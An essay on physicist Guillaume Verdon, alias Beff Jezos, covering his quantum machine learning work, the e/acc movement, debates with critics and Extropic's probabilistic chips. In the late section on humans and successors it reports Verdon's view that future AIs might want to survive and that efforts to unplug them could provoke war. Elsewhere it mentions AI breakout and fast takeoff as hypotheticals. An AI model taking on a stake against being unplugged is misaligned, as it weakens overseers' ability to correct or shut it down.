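# Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos): career and public positions

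## From quantum machine learning at Alphabet to the Beff Jezos account

Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum machine learning at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and in 2022 co-founded Extropic, which designs AI chips. Far more people know Verdon as Beff Jezos, a pun on the name of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the name on the X (formerly Twitter) account @BasedBeffJezos. Through that account, Verdon became the best-known voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), a movement that began online in 2022 and whose followers want to speed up technological progress, especially in AI.

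The movement's name is partly a joke at the expense of effective altruism, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of them fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, an older school of thought associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who sees technology and capitalism as forces that will break up the existing social order if they run fast enough. Followers of e/acc call people who expect catastrophe from AI "doomers" and people who want to slow it down "decels".

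### Waterloo and Alphabet

Verdon studied mathematics and physics at McGill University in Montreal, then went to the University of Waterloo in Ontario to work with the physicist Achim Kempf. His papers from that time carry the surname Verdon-Akzam and concern quantum energy teleportation. In this process, two parties hold separate parts of one system in its lowest-energy state. Neither can extract energy by acting on their own part alone, but the parts are correlated. If the first party measures their part, which takes energy, and sends the second party only the result, the second can use it to choose an operation that extracts a little energy from their own part.

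In *Asymptotically Limitless Quantum Energy Teleportation via Qudit Probes* (2015), Verdon-Akzam, Martín-Martínez and Kempf proposed a version of quantum energy teleportation in which the energy falls off more slowly with distance than the stray direct coupling between the two sites. Verdon defended a master's thesis on the subject on December 15, 2016, according to the University of Waterloo's *Master's Defense* (2016) notice. The thesis, *Probing Quantum Fields* (Verdon-Akzam, 2017), added protocols that make fuller use of the correlations and better ways of measuring quantum fields. *A review of applications of Quantum Energy Teleportation* (2025) cites this work as an example of the fully quantum form of the protocol, in which a quantum channel replaces the ordinary message.

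Verdon stayed at Waterloo for doctoral study, again under Kempf, but it is unclear whether he completed the doctorate. The Org's company profile, *Guillaume Verdon*, lists a Waterloo PhD in applied mathematics and quantum information, and the podcaster Lex Fridman mentioned a PhD when introducing him in December 2023. Neither gives a year or a thesis title, and other biographies list only the master's degree. The Org's profile was not carefully prepared, since it also lists Verdon as running Extropic and leading research at Alphabet at the same time. The Waterloo defence and thesis records are for the master's. Without a doctoral record, it is safe to say only that Verdon has a master's degree and did doctoral research.

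According to short biographies, Verdon also co-founded Everettian Technologies in 2017 and was its chief scientific officer. They describe it as an early Canadian quantum machine learning startup named after the physicist Hugh Everett III, but they cite no document for any of this.

Verdon's change of field is better documented, because he has explained it at length. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he describes wanting from childhood to find a theory of everything, working on black holes and quantum cosmology, and then having "a sort of crisis of faith". He came to think that building machines to help people perceive, predict and control the world was a better goal than finding a handful of equations for the universe. Quantum machine learning, in which part of a learning model runs on a quantum computer, seemed to him the way to do it. By September 2019 he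 was at X, Alphabet's laboratory for long-shot projects. An August 2021 paper lists him at Google Quantum AI and Sandbox, another Alphabet unit, and still at Waterloo.

### TensorFlow Quantum

That paper describes the project most often linked with Verdon's name in physics. Google released TensorFlow Quantum (TFQ) in 2020 as an open-source library for training models that combine quantum circuits with ordinary neural networks. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Some of those operations have adjustable angles, which serve the same purpose as the weights in a neural network. Current quantum processors are small and make many errors, so researchers run as much of the model as they can on a conventional computer.

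In *TensorFlow Quantum*, Broughton, Verdon and colleagues (2020) combined Cirq, Google's tool for writing quantum circuits, with TensorFlow, its tool for training neural networks. The team considered passing the quantum state itself from one TensorFlow operation to the next but rejected the idea for two reasons. A real processor would have had to hold the state in memory while instructions arrived over a slow connection, and every change of circuit would have meant rebuilding the program's structure. TensorFlow Quantum instead takes whole circuits as data and returns numbers.

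In the paper's smallest example, a model sorts the states of a single qubit into two classes. Each state can be drawn as a point on a sphere. The example scatters 200 points around two directions on that sphere, at 1 and 4 radians around a circle through the poles, and the model has to identify which cluster each point belongs to.

The circuit rotates the qubit by an adjustable angle θ, then measures it along the vertical axis. A single measurement gives only +1 or −1, but the average over many runs is the cosine of the angle between the rotated state and the axis. With no rotation, the two cluster centres would average about 0.54 and −0.65. A turn of about 0.93 radians in the right direction moves them almost exactly to the poles, where the averages are very nearly +1 and −1 and the clusters are easiest to separate. A small classical network converts the average into two probabilities, one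 for each cluster, and a cost function compares these with the correct label.

What remains is to find the good value of θ automatically, and this is where TFQ earns its keep. Neural networks train by backpropagation: the computer works backwards from the error to find how much each adjustable number contributed to it. Inside a quantum circuit there are no intermediate values to read off, since looking at them would disturb the state. One way round this is to run the circuit twice more, with θ a quarter turn higher and a quarter turn lower. If f(θ) is the average reading, its slope is exactly

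f′(θ) = [f(θ + π/2) − f(θ − π/2)] / 2.

TFQ multiplies this slope by the slope of the loss with respect to the reading, which TensorFlow can already calculate for the classical half. The product shows which way to turn θ. The same update adjusts the classical weights, and the example repeats the process over the data 50 times.

Any laptop can simulate one qubit, so the example shows how the software's parts connect but doesn't test whether quantum hardware helps. Most users would have run TFQ on simulated qubits anyway, and the team supplied a simulator for this. At 30 qubits, it was about ten times as fast as Cirq's own simulator on densely connected circuits and about a hundred times as fast on sparser ones.

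Verdon is the second of the paper's 29 authors, after Michael Broughton, and one of three who gave a contact address. That supports calling Verdon a leading contributor to TFQ, but not calling the library Verdon's own. The third author, Trevor McCourt, later co-founded Extropic with Verdon.

### How the hope of a quantum advantage has fared

Verdon was first author of an earlier paper from X, *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (Verdon, McCourt and colleagues, 2019). It proposed trainable circuits in which qubits interact only where a given graph (a set of nodes joined by links) has a link. Nodes or repeated steps in these circuits can share parameters to make training easier. In small simulations, Verdon and his colleagues used the circuits to recover the couplings of a magnetic system from its behaviour over time, prepare an entangled state across seven nodes, find clusters in graphs, and tell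 whether two graphs of 6 or 15 nodes had the same structure.

Sharifi and Shirazi (2026), in *Quantum Graph Neural Networks*, a survey of the field that grew from this work, credit Verdon and his co-authors with the first formal version of the idea. They also report that no such network has yet beaten a strong classical one on ordinary graph data. Results come mostly from simulations on small graphs, and typically match classical models or use fewer parameters. They find that building in symmetry has the best support of any design principle in the field. One variant in the 2019 paper does this by giving every node the same parameters, so that relabelling the nodes changes nothing.

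Trainable quantum circuits, including TFQ's, tend to develop barren plateaus as they become more expressive. These are regions where the slope of the cost function shrinks exponentially with circuit size, so training has little to guide it. Researchers can avoid the plateaus by restricting the circuit, but *Mind the gaps* (2025), a review of the obstacles to useful quantum computing, reports that restricted circuits also tend to be easier to simulate on a classical computer. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) suggests that, for natural families of circuits, a proof that there are no plateaus may imply that a classical computer can do the same computation. It names some artificial exceptions and treats the question as open.

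Broughton and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They wrote that nobody had yet proved a speedup for such methods on practical classical problems, and they were more hopeful about data from quantum systems. They also reported that several existing quantum models slightly outperformed classical ones at small sizes but fell well behind them beyond 10 to 15 qubits.

In April 2026, a different approach produced the kind of result the field had wanted. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) proved that a small quantum computer can classify and compress huge classical datasets, and that any classical machine would have to be exponentially larger to match its performance. The quantum machine uses each data sample once and discards it, so it never has to store the dataset. In simulations on film reviews and on gene activity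 in single cells, the quantum method used fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits, while the tested classical methods needed ten thousand to a million times as many units of memory. Five of the paper's seven authors had worked on TFQ, but Verdon was not one of the seven.

The gain is in memory, and it requires error-corrected qubits. *Mind the gaps* estimates that each of these may take around a thousand physical qubits in a demanding calculation. Even so, the poor record of trainable circuits does not prove that quantum machine learning was a dead end, because a theorem now supports the general hope, though not the method Verdon worked on.

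By then Verdon had been gone for years. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he lost faith in quantum computing near the end of his time at Alphabet, after about eight years in the field. He argued that quantum mechanics governs the very small and cosmology the very large, while proteins, gases and living things sit in between, where random thermal fluctuations matter most. Extropic's chips grew out of that idea, and Verdon says the Beff Jezos account did too.

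### The first e/acc posts

The account began as an outlet from the secrecy of Verdon's work. Alphabet's X lab kept its projects secret even from other Google employees, and Verdon had continued the habit at the new startup. Writing under a pseudonym felt different to Verdon, who told Fridman, "I had unclamped some variables in my brain." Verdon left Alphabet and bought "about 100K of GPUs", the processors that run most AI models. While working on the startup, Verdon used the account to try applying ideas from physics to economies and societies.

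The first known e/acc text is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Verdon names only bayeslord, whose identity is still not public, as a co-founder. Beff Jezos and bayeslord signed the movement's best-known statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which appeared on July 10, 2022, and set out a physics-based justification for e/acc.

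Nadia Asparouhova described the early reception of e/acc in *Tech Strikes Back*, an early 2024 essay in The New Atlantis. Several people asked what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the group "absolutely bonkers". Jezos later conceded that the announcement had been a bit of a "shitpost", internet slang for a deliberately silly provocation.

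e/acc spread anyway. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" on their profiles. Asparouhova also lists Chris Prucha of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee of Intercom, and the science investor Jim O'Neill among those whose attention it caught. Adding a tag to a profile takes little effort, and it is hard to know how many of these people accepted the physics. Asparouhova's explanation for e/acc's appeal doesn't depend on whether they did. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, and an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems, leading technologists were warning the public about their own work. Many in the industry disliked this, and e/acc gave them a short way to say so. In an informal poll, followers split about evenly between left and right.

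### Forbes names Verdon

On December 1, 2023, Forbes identified Verdon as the person behind the account. Its main evidence was a comparison of Verdon's voice in recorded talks with Jezos's voice in X's live audio rooms. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver confirmed the match. Forbes defended publication as in the public interest. Verdon then confirmed the story and disclosed the company. He later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "they had me cornered at that point".

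Verdon objected that reporters had gone through securities filings and a private Facebook page and had contacted Extropic's investors, the closest thing a founder has to a boss. He thought it arbitrary that an account should become a matter of public interest on reaching 50,000 followers. More important to him, he had wanted readers to judge the ideas without knowing his job or record, and he believed the account could criticise powerful AI companies only while they did not know where to apply pressure. He argued that if every anonymous critic loses anonymity at a certain size, speech is suppressed.

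This argument has some merit, but Verdon also supplied much of the case against it. In the same conversation, he said that many executives at AI companies cared what the e/acc community thought of their moves. That gave him influence over an important industry, and the account's readers did not know he was starting an AI hardware company. Even if a follower count is a poor test of public interest, an undisclosed business stake in the subject is a much better one.

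Fridman also objected that a rule protecting anonymous accounts would protect large numbers of bots. Verdon was unworried and said that language models should have freedom of speech too, because some of them would eventually have good points to make about running a civilization. Fridman replied that large numbers of bots might reduce the variety of opinion Verdon wanted to preserve.

Verdon has kept posting and has become much more visible despite the fear of being silenced, though outsiders cannot know what he has left unsaid.

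### The persona and its critics

Before December 2023, Verdon kept his work as a physicist separate from the Jezos persona. He gave technical talks as Verdon, including one at a 2018 conference on adiabatic quantum computing, and posted memes and spoke in audio rooms as Jezos. Afterwards he kept an account under each name and began to appear in person as the face of e/acc. His interview with Fridman, published on December 29, 2023, was the first long one to reach a wide audience. He has since spoken at TEDAI San Francisco. Although the movement he founded has a reputation for mockery, he has also had long debates with Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, on the programme *Machine Learning Street Talk*, and with Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

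The memes are deliberate. Verdon told Fridman that pessimism about technology was spreading in late 2021 and early 2022 because social media algorithms amplified it. He thinks such moods are "hyperstitious", meaning that belief in a bad future makes it more likely, and that optimism works the same way. He therefore set out to "engineer a movement of viral optimism", and used jokes because they spread further than essays.

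Some critics object to the content of the jokes. Mother Jones quoted a Jezos post that began "Giving money to charity is a waste" and advised readers to invest in startups instead. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, treats both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin layer of philosophy over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) names Verdon as a leader and argues that the movement's "accelerate or die" is a false choice that puts technology ahead of human dignity.

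The musician Grimes, who moves in the same circles, made a more practical complaint in an audio discussion in March 2023. "You are freaking people out," Grimes told the founders. She warned that the panic was leading non-profits to push for regulation, the last thing e/acc wanted. That December, Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, cited the movement at a defence forum as an example of an attitude too dangerous for AI. Her speech supports Grimes's remark that powerful people were watching, though it does not prove that the memes hastened any rule.

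The style has also made the founders harder to understand. Both Jezos and bayeslord have said repeatedly that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare and object to fear being the main guide. Few people would guess this from a feed full of jokes about "doomers" and "decels". Many readers evidently concluded that e/acc opposed alignment work, and bayeslord eventually lost patience and wrote of never wanting to see another tweet claiming this.

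## Why Verdon wants faster progress, and what critics answer

Verdon's case for speed starts with the physics of life and only later gets to AI. Beff Jezos and bayeslord set it out in the July 2022 *Notes* as a loose list of points. In order, the argument runs like this:

1. Life arose by dissipative adaptation. This is the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source tends to settle into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well. In the *Notes*, "matter reconfigures itself" to draw energy from its environment and so preserve and copy itself.
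2. The same process favours whatever captures more free energy, which is energy available to do work. The universe "exponentially favors" futures where matter has become better at this.
3. Intelligence and markets carry the process on. "Capitalism is hence a form of intelligence", because it moves resources to wherever they help civilization grow.
4. People should therefore speed the process up. Effective accelerationism "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'".

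Everything before the last line describes the world. The last line tells people what to do, and it needs support of its own.

### What the physics proves

A film of billiard balls rolling to a stop looks absurd in reverse, because heat in the cloth would have to gather itself and push the balls. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the website LessWrong, uses this example to explain the physics behind England's work. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to run backwards. England's 2013 inequality makes this exact:

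β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ln[π(II→I) / π(I→II)] + ΔS ≥ 0

I and II are two observable conditions of a system, such as a dish with one bacterium and the same dish with two. π(I→II) is the probability that the system goes from I to II in a given time, and π(II→I) is the probability that it goes back. ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat released to the surroundings as the system goes from I to II, and ΔS is the change in the system's internal entropy, in units of Boltzmann's constant k. β is 1/kT, where T is the temperature of the surroundings.

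Rearranged, the inequality means that the change from I to II can be at most exp(β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ΔS) times as likely as its reversal. If the system releases 10kT of heat and its internal entropy stays the same, the ratio can't exceed about 22,000.

This is an upper limit. A process that is hard to undo has to release heat or raise the system's internal entropy, but releasing heat doesn't cause any particular outcome, as when a kettle gives off a lot of heat without building anything.

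England also applied the inequality to things that copy themselves. If g is the rate of copying, δ the rate of decay, and q and Δs the heat and internal entropy produced per copy, then ln(g/δ) ≤ βq + Δs. An organism that copies itself quickly and decays slowly must therefore release a minimum amount of heat. Natural selection favors fast copying and durability, but producing extra heat gives an organism no advantage. The *Notes* therefore treat a limit on evolution as its cause when they describe evolution as "a special case of this principle".

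The inequality places almost no constraint on civilizations. At room temperature one joule is about 2.4 × 10²⁰ kT, so a single joule of waste heat puts the ceiling too high to rule anything out. The inequality also doesn't favour any pace of change, because a civilization that grows slowly satisfies it as easily as one that grows fast.

*Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, a later paper by England and colleagues, comes closer to what Verdon needs because it compares two possible futures of the same system. The LessWrong essay finds no mistake in the derivation. Which future is more likely depends on four factors: how near each one is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system could return from it, how much work the system dissipates on average in getting there, and how much that amount varies between routes. More dissipation makes a future more likely only if the other three factors are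 equal. They seldom are, and calculating them for a planet would require working out all its chemistry and biology first.

The essay applies the idea to a tree sealed off with its soil. The tree turns sunlight into heat, but bare soil would do much the same. Mercury is a harder case for Verdon because it is dead despite receiving roughly as much total sunlight as Earth. It gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much per unit of area but has 0.38 times the radius. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's conditions, since no known outside source drives it.

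Verdon can fairly claim that living things survive by capturing free energy and that physics leaves room for many more of them, but neither point is enough to show that the universe "exponentially favors" bigger civilizations.

### Selection and variety

The *Notes* treat companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and argue that competition is better than central control at finding good uses for those resources. For this argument, Verdon and bayeslord rely on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Verdon still relied on the theorem in a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, where he accused people who fear AI of trying to "kill variance" so that they can feel in control.

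To see how the theorem works, suppose two firms start at the same size, one growing at 2% a year and the other at 6%. Their average growth rate starts at 4% and rises at 0.04 percentage points a year, because the faster firm makes up a growing share of the total. This increase equals the variance of the two growth rates.

But after a century the faster firm accounts for about 98% of the total, and the variance has fallen by 93%. Selection uses up the variety it works on, so it stops unless new competitors keep arriving.

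In July 2026 roon, a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's staff, raised an extreme case of this difficulty, in which a single successful replicator takes nearly all the available energy and ends the variety that Verdon values. Verdon's usual answer to monopoly is that markets keep producing challengers, as they have so far in AI. That works only while challengers can still get resources, and roon's replicator would leave them almost none.

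Verdon has a similar worry. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities between one company or country and the rest, and he wants to spread those capabilities widely to prevent it. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" that the *Notes* ask for, because somebody has to steer a process that can end in monopoly.

### From a tendency to a duty

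Even if physics did favour growth, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to help, a point that goes back to the philosopher David Hume. A reader made it in a comment under the *Notes*, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil. The LessWrong essay observes that infant death was natural too, and people did well to resist it. It adds that a real law, such as gravity, acts on people whether or not they support it, so if people can choose slower growth, the tendency can't be very strong.

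Verdon's best reply is that cultures that resist growth lose to those that don't. His slogan for this is "accelerate or die". Hsu imagined a world in which one region holds AI back and another develops it without restraint, and Verdon agreed that the slower region would fade out. This is a much better argument than the "will of the universe" because it doesn't require drawing moral conclusions from thermodynamics. Anyone who wants their family, language or religion to last has a reason to keep up with rivals who might displace them.

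But this is only a reason to grow fast enough to survive, which may be much slower than the full speed Verdon wants. It is no reason to build something that would destroy what one hoped to preserve. A group can also grow in number while restricting technology. Hsu joked that people who dislike the future can always join the Amish, who have roughly doubled in number every 20 years despite such restrictions. They do, however, rely on a technologically advanced country to defend them.

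The reply also works only if a faster rival exists. Hsu pointed out that people who fear AI would answer with a world government, which would leave no such rival. Verdon replied that this government would be tyrannical and would stagnate. He may be right, but that is a political argument that doesn't rely on England's physics.

Verdon also tries to redefine the good. Many effective altruists want more pleasure and less suffering, but Verdon considers pleasure and pain only a "biased and noisy estimator" of how likely a creature is to persist. He argues that people who chase pleasure end up with slot machines and drugs. He would instead measure persistence by the free energy a system captures. For a civilization, that means its place on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much power they use.

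Slot machines are a fair objection to caring only about pleasure. But pain can be bad in itself even if it evolved as a survival signal, and that applies as much to someone in agony who will live to ninety as to someone who is dying.

The proposed measure also depends partly on human values. Hsu explained it by imagining aliens who visit the solar system. They ignore sunlight warming a planet, a natural process, but are impressed by a species that captures half its star's energy and does "non-trivial things" with it. Verdon accepted this as a fair account of what e/acc wants. But no equation separates trivial uses of energy from non-trivial ones, so somebody has to judge, and that judgment involves human values.

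### The debate with Connor Leahy

Leahy raised the same gap in ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, a three-hour debate published on February 3, 2024, by asking what limits Verdon would put on growth. Verdon eventually agreed that some technologies might deserve a ban. They also argued over an imaginary device that could trigger false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical shift of space to a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached.

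*My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, one listener's running notes on LessWrong, paraphrases an exchange about e/acc's goal. Verdon said that e/acc seeks to maximise free energy, and Leahy asked whether it should then want the vacuum to collapse. The listener thought this was bad faith because any value looks monstrous at its extreme. For example, a love of puppies taken that far would leave nobody to grow food. A commenter replied that extremes were the point, because a powerful AI might push its goal that far and Verdon's stated goal included no exception such as "not when it kills you".

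Who is right depends on whether Verdon thinks growth is the only thing that ultimately matters. In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Verdon kept switching between modest and much bolder claims. But he also records that Verdon briefly admitted that growth and free energy were not his only final values. If growth has to be weighed against other things, thermodynamics can't determine how fast to go, and the dispute is over how much risk to take.

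Near the end, Leahy argued that if people keep rolling dice and never remove the bad faces, "eventually you roll death". If each roll carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 rolls is 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is under 1%.

But the chance of ruin doesn't have to stay the same. If each new technology also makes people better at handling the next, the risk may fall fast enough for them to survive indefinitely. Standing still has dangers too. On Manifold, Verdon imagined a civilization that gave up technology and then couldn't stop an asteroid.

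When Leahy said that policy and institutions had to improve, Verdon agreed but thought it was "far too early". Leahy asked when the right time would be. Verdon had no answer beyond "not now", and the debate stalled there. A listener sided with Verdon, comparing the worry to planning for overpopulation on Mars. A commenter compared it instead to a comet with a 10% chance of hitting Earth in a hundred years, because nobody would wait until the last week to prepare for that.

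The comet is the better comparison if preparation takes a long time. Verdon could have answered Leahy's question by naming a result that would change his mind, such as an AI breaking out of its test environment. Without one, he could keep saying it is too early until there is no time left to prepare.

### Runaway AI, markets and self-fulfilling fears

Verdon has three main reasons for thinking that fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown. One is that he doubts there will be a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself so quickly that people lose control. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, he said he expected "one big exponential" and no "hyperbolic singularity".

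If an AI's ability A grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so that dA/dt = kA, it grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals and staying finite. If the rate is proportional to the square of A, so that dA/dt = kA², then A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), where A₀ is the starting level, and A becomes infinite at time 1/(kA₀). Nothing physical becomes infinite, so Verdon is surely right to reject that. But exponential growth can also be alarmingly fast. If ability doubled every month, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months.

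In 2026 Verdon was more dismissive, telling his Manifold interviewers that people who had predicted overnight self-improvement did not understand optimisation theory or the thermodynamic limits of computation. Those limits are real, but by Verdon's own account they are far off. He looked forward in the same interview to "10,000 times more intelligence per watt".

He also trusts markets. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so customers will avoid unreliable systems and developers will build safer ones. He compared the process to the domestication of wolves. Fridman replied that markets suffer from manipulation and poor information, and cited the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon answered that humans working with AI make a strong combination, and that it wasn't clear AI alone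 would beat it.

This view is reasonable for ordinary faults, because a company whose product keeps failing loses customers. The mechanism is weakest for the disasters at issue. Buyers can't easily see a rare fault in advance, and liability deters a firm only up to the amount it could pay, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

Verdon refuses to give a probability of catastrophe. He argues that complex systems are chaotic, so small uncertainties grow until forecasts are useless, and that evolution has primed people to dwell on frightening outcomes. This is a good argument against false precision, but it also counts against his claim, in the same interview, that the laws of physics make the future statistically "better and grander". He was also willing to say that tyranny through concentrated AI was much more likely than the scenarios other people feared.

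The third reason had become his favourite by 2026. On Manifold he applied his old warning about self-fulfilling pessimism directly to AI, saying that people obsessed with doom steer towards it, as drivers steer towards what they look at. He compared this with researchers who study dangerous viruses and let one escape. He also blamed Anthropic's trouble with the US government over its Fable and Mythos models on the company's interest in cyberattacks, but offered no evidence that it had trained the models for such attacks.

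History partly supports Verdon, since some people who feared AI evidently did help to build it. One of the interviewers, John Greer, recalled that Sam Altman of OpenAI had given some credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI catastrophe. Verdon agreed that warnings about human-level AI had alerted laboratory leaders to a valuable product and helped them recruit.

Verdon goes much further when he tells worried people that AI doom becomes much less likely if they stop thinking about it. Yet he had praised satellites that warn of solar flares, and those exist because people thought about solar flares. He also breaks his own rule. When Hsu asked for a nightmare scenario, Verdon said he almost didn't want to give anyone ideas, then described a world government using a single AI to control the population. If warnings bring about what they describe, his are no safer than Yudkowsky's.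 What matters is whether people use the fear to build a dangerous system or to make one safer.

### Humans and their successors

The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon is among those who consider themselves "post-humanists", and the text argues that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. It dismisses the fear of intelligent machines with no inner experience because it says they would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. Nothing in the thermodynamics supports that claim, and if it is wrong, the process could spread intelligence across the galaxy without consciousness.

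By December 2023 Verdon was placing more emphasis on humans. When Fridman asked whether AI replacing humanity scared him, he said the most likely future was one in which people augment themselves with AI and live alongside other AI that is not tied to biology. He conceded that "we may dilute ourselves" but expected much greater prosperity in return.

In 2026 Verdon described a symbiosis between humans and AI, in which AI might help people redesign their genes to live longer or settle on Mars. He called biology "totally underexplored". He also wanted people to consider the machines' side. He said today's systems have little interest in surviving, but if that changes, a movement intent on unplugging them could provoke the war between humans and machines that it fears.

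Verdon's tone has softened since 2022, and he now describes many more ways for humans to take part, but his underlying view has hardly changed. Hsu asked what he would say to people who would veto any future without humans, however splendid. Verdon replied that a species that doesn't change loses fitness and dies out, and that he was "at peace" with every path, including machines with no link to humanity. His answer is a prediction about who will survive, so it gives someone who thinks the loss of humanity would be a disaster no reason to think otherwise.

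## Energy: using more of it, and building chips that need less

Verdon measures a civilization by the energy it captures, so he wants people to use far more energy. He also wants AI to get far more out of each watt. In a July 29 announcement, Extropic (2026) combined the two aims in a formula that defines a country's "total intelligence production" as the watts it generates multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt.

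The formula is true by definition, since the watts cancel out. It treats every watt as if it ran AI. Nobody has a general unit of intelligence, so the second factor can be measured only for a particular task, such as images per joule at a given quality. The formula is still useful for comparing how fast each factor could grow.

### Climbing the Kardashev scale

The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the Kardashev scale into a continuous measure:

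K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power a civilization uses, in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives K ≈ 0.73. A Type I civilization, with K = 1, uses 10¹⁶ watts, or 500 times as much. Reaching that level would take about 314 years at 2% annual growth, or about 127 years at 5%. A chip that did the same work with a hundredth of the energy would raise AI output as much as 233 years of 2% growth in the power supply.

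The case for using more energy is strong at today's levels. Cheap power lets people desalinate water, make fertiliser and cool their homes, and billions of people still have too little of it. But the case weakens well before Type I. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At Type I, or 10¹⁶ watts, that heat would average about 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with the roughly 4 watts per square metre trapped by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. Industry could also move into space. But a Type I civilization that ran on nuclear power and stayed on Earth would have a serious heat problem.

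The scale also doesn't measure efficiency. If Extropic's chips let a country do a hundred times more computing with the same electricity, its K would not change. Verdon's best answer is that efficiency tends to increase demand, as William Stanley Jevons observed of coal and steam engines in 1865. If an AI task needs a tenth of the energy and people run twenty times as many, total energy use doubles. That would suit Verdon, but he is not promising that efficient chips will reduce AI's electricity use.

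Extropic argues that energy is already the limit on AI. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025), which Verdon co-wrote, cites an estimate that AI data centres could use around 10% of US energy by 2030. Grid connections are an obstacle, but electricity is a small part of a GPU's total cost. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so running one at full power for a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $610, while the processor itself costs tens of thousands of dollars. A more efficient chip therefore also needs a low purchase price for the amount of computing it does.

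### From quantum thermal states to pbits

The idea behind the chips appears in Verdon's quantum research at X. Verdon, Marks and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum Hamiltonian-Based Models and the Variational Quantum Thermalizer Algorithm*, wanted to prepare thermal states. A thermal state is the mixture of low- and high-energy states that a system settles into at a given temperature. Their algorithm adjusts a model until it minimises

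βE − S,

where E is the model's average energy, S is its entropy (a measure of how spread out its states are) and β is one divided by the temperature. Low energy favours a single best state and high entropy favours a wide spread, so the minimum is a compromise.

A single bit shows how this works. Suppose its two states have energies 0 and 1, β is 1, and p is the chance of finding it in the higher state. The quantity to minimise is

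p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The free energy is 0 if the bit is always in the lower state and −0.193 if both states are equally likely. Its minimum, about −0.313, occurs when p/(1 − p) = 1/e, where p, the chance of the higher state, is about 26.9%. In a colder system, with β = 3, that chance falls to 4.7%.

Verdon and colleagues split the work between a classical computer, which handled the randomness and calculated the entropy, and a quantum circuit, which added quantum correlations. The circuit left the entropy unchanged, so the quantum computer only had to estimate the energy. The paper compares this approach with energy-based models in ordinary machine learning, where the probability of an outcome falls exponentially as its energy rises. Extropic went on to use energy-based models without a quantum computer.

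Its basic circuit is the pbit, whose output voltage jumps between a high level (1) and a low level (0) because of random electrical noise in its transistors. A control voltage sets the share of time it spends at each level. An engineer could set a pbit to be high 26.9% of the time and read it 1,000 times, waiting long enough between readings for each to be independent of the last. About 269 of the readings would be 1s, and no processor would have to calculate random numbers.

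One pbit is only a biased coin. In *TSU 101* (2025), Extropic explains how connected pbits produce more complicated patterns through Gibbs sampling. Take two pbits with values of +1 or −1 and a connection of strength 0.5 that favours agreement. Then:

1. Start both at random.
2. Read the second pbit. If it is +1, set the first to come up +1 with probability 73.1%. If it is −1, use 26.9%.
3. Let the first pbit settle on a new value.
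4. Update the second in the same way, using the first one's new value.
5. Repeat.

In the long run the two pbits have the same value 73.1% of the time, which is exactly the probability given by the energy function. Calculating the probabilities directly means adding up a term for every possible combination of values, which is easy for two pbits but infeasible for thousands. Gibbs sampling avoids this because each pbit's update depends only on its neighbours' values. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, all the black squares can update together while the white ones stay fixed, and then the white squares update while the black ones stay fixed.

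The method can get stuck. A model trained on photographs gives low energy to images of dogs and aeroplanes but high energy to anything in between, so a sampler that changes the image a little at a time may never get from one to the other. Extropic's solution is to chain together several simpler energy-based models, each of which removes some noise from the output of the one before. It borrows this idea from diffusion models, which many image generators use.

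### From X0 to Z1

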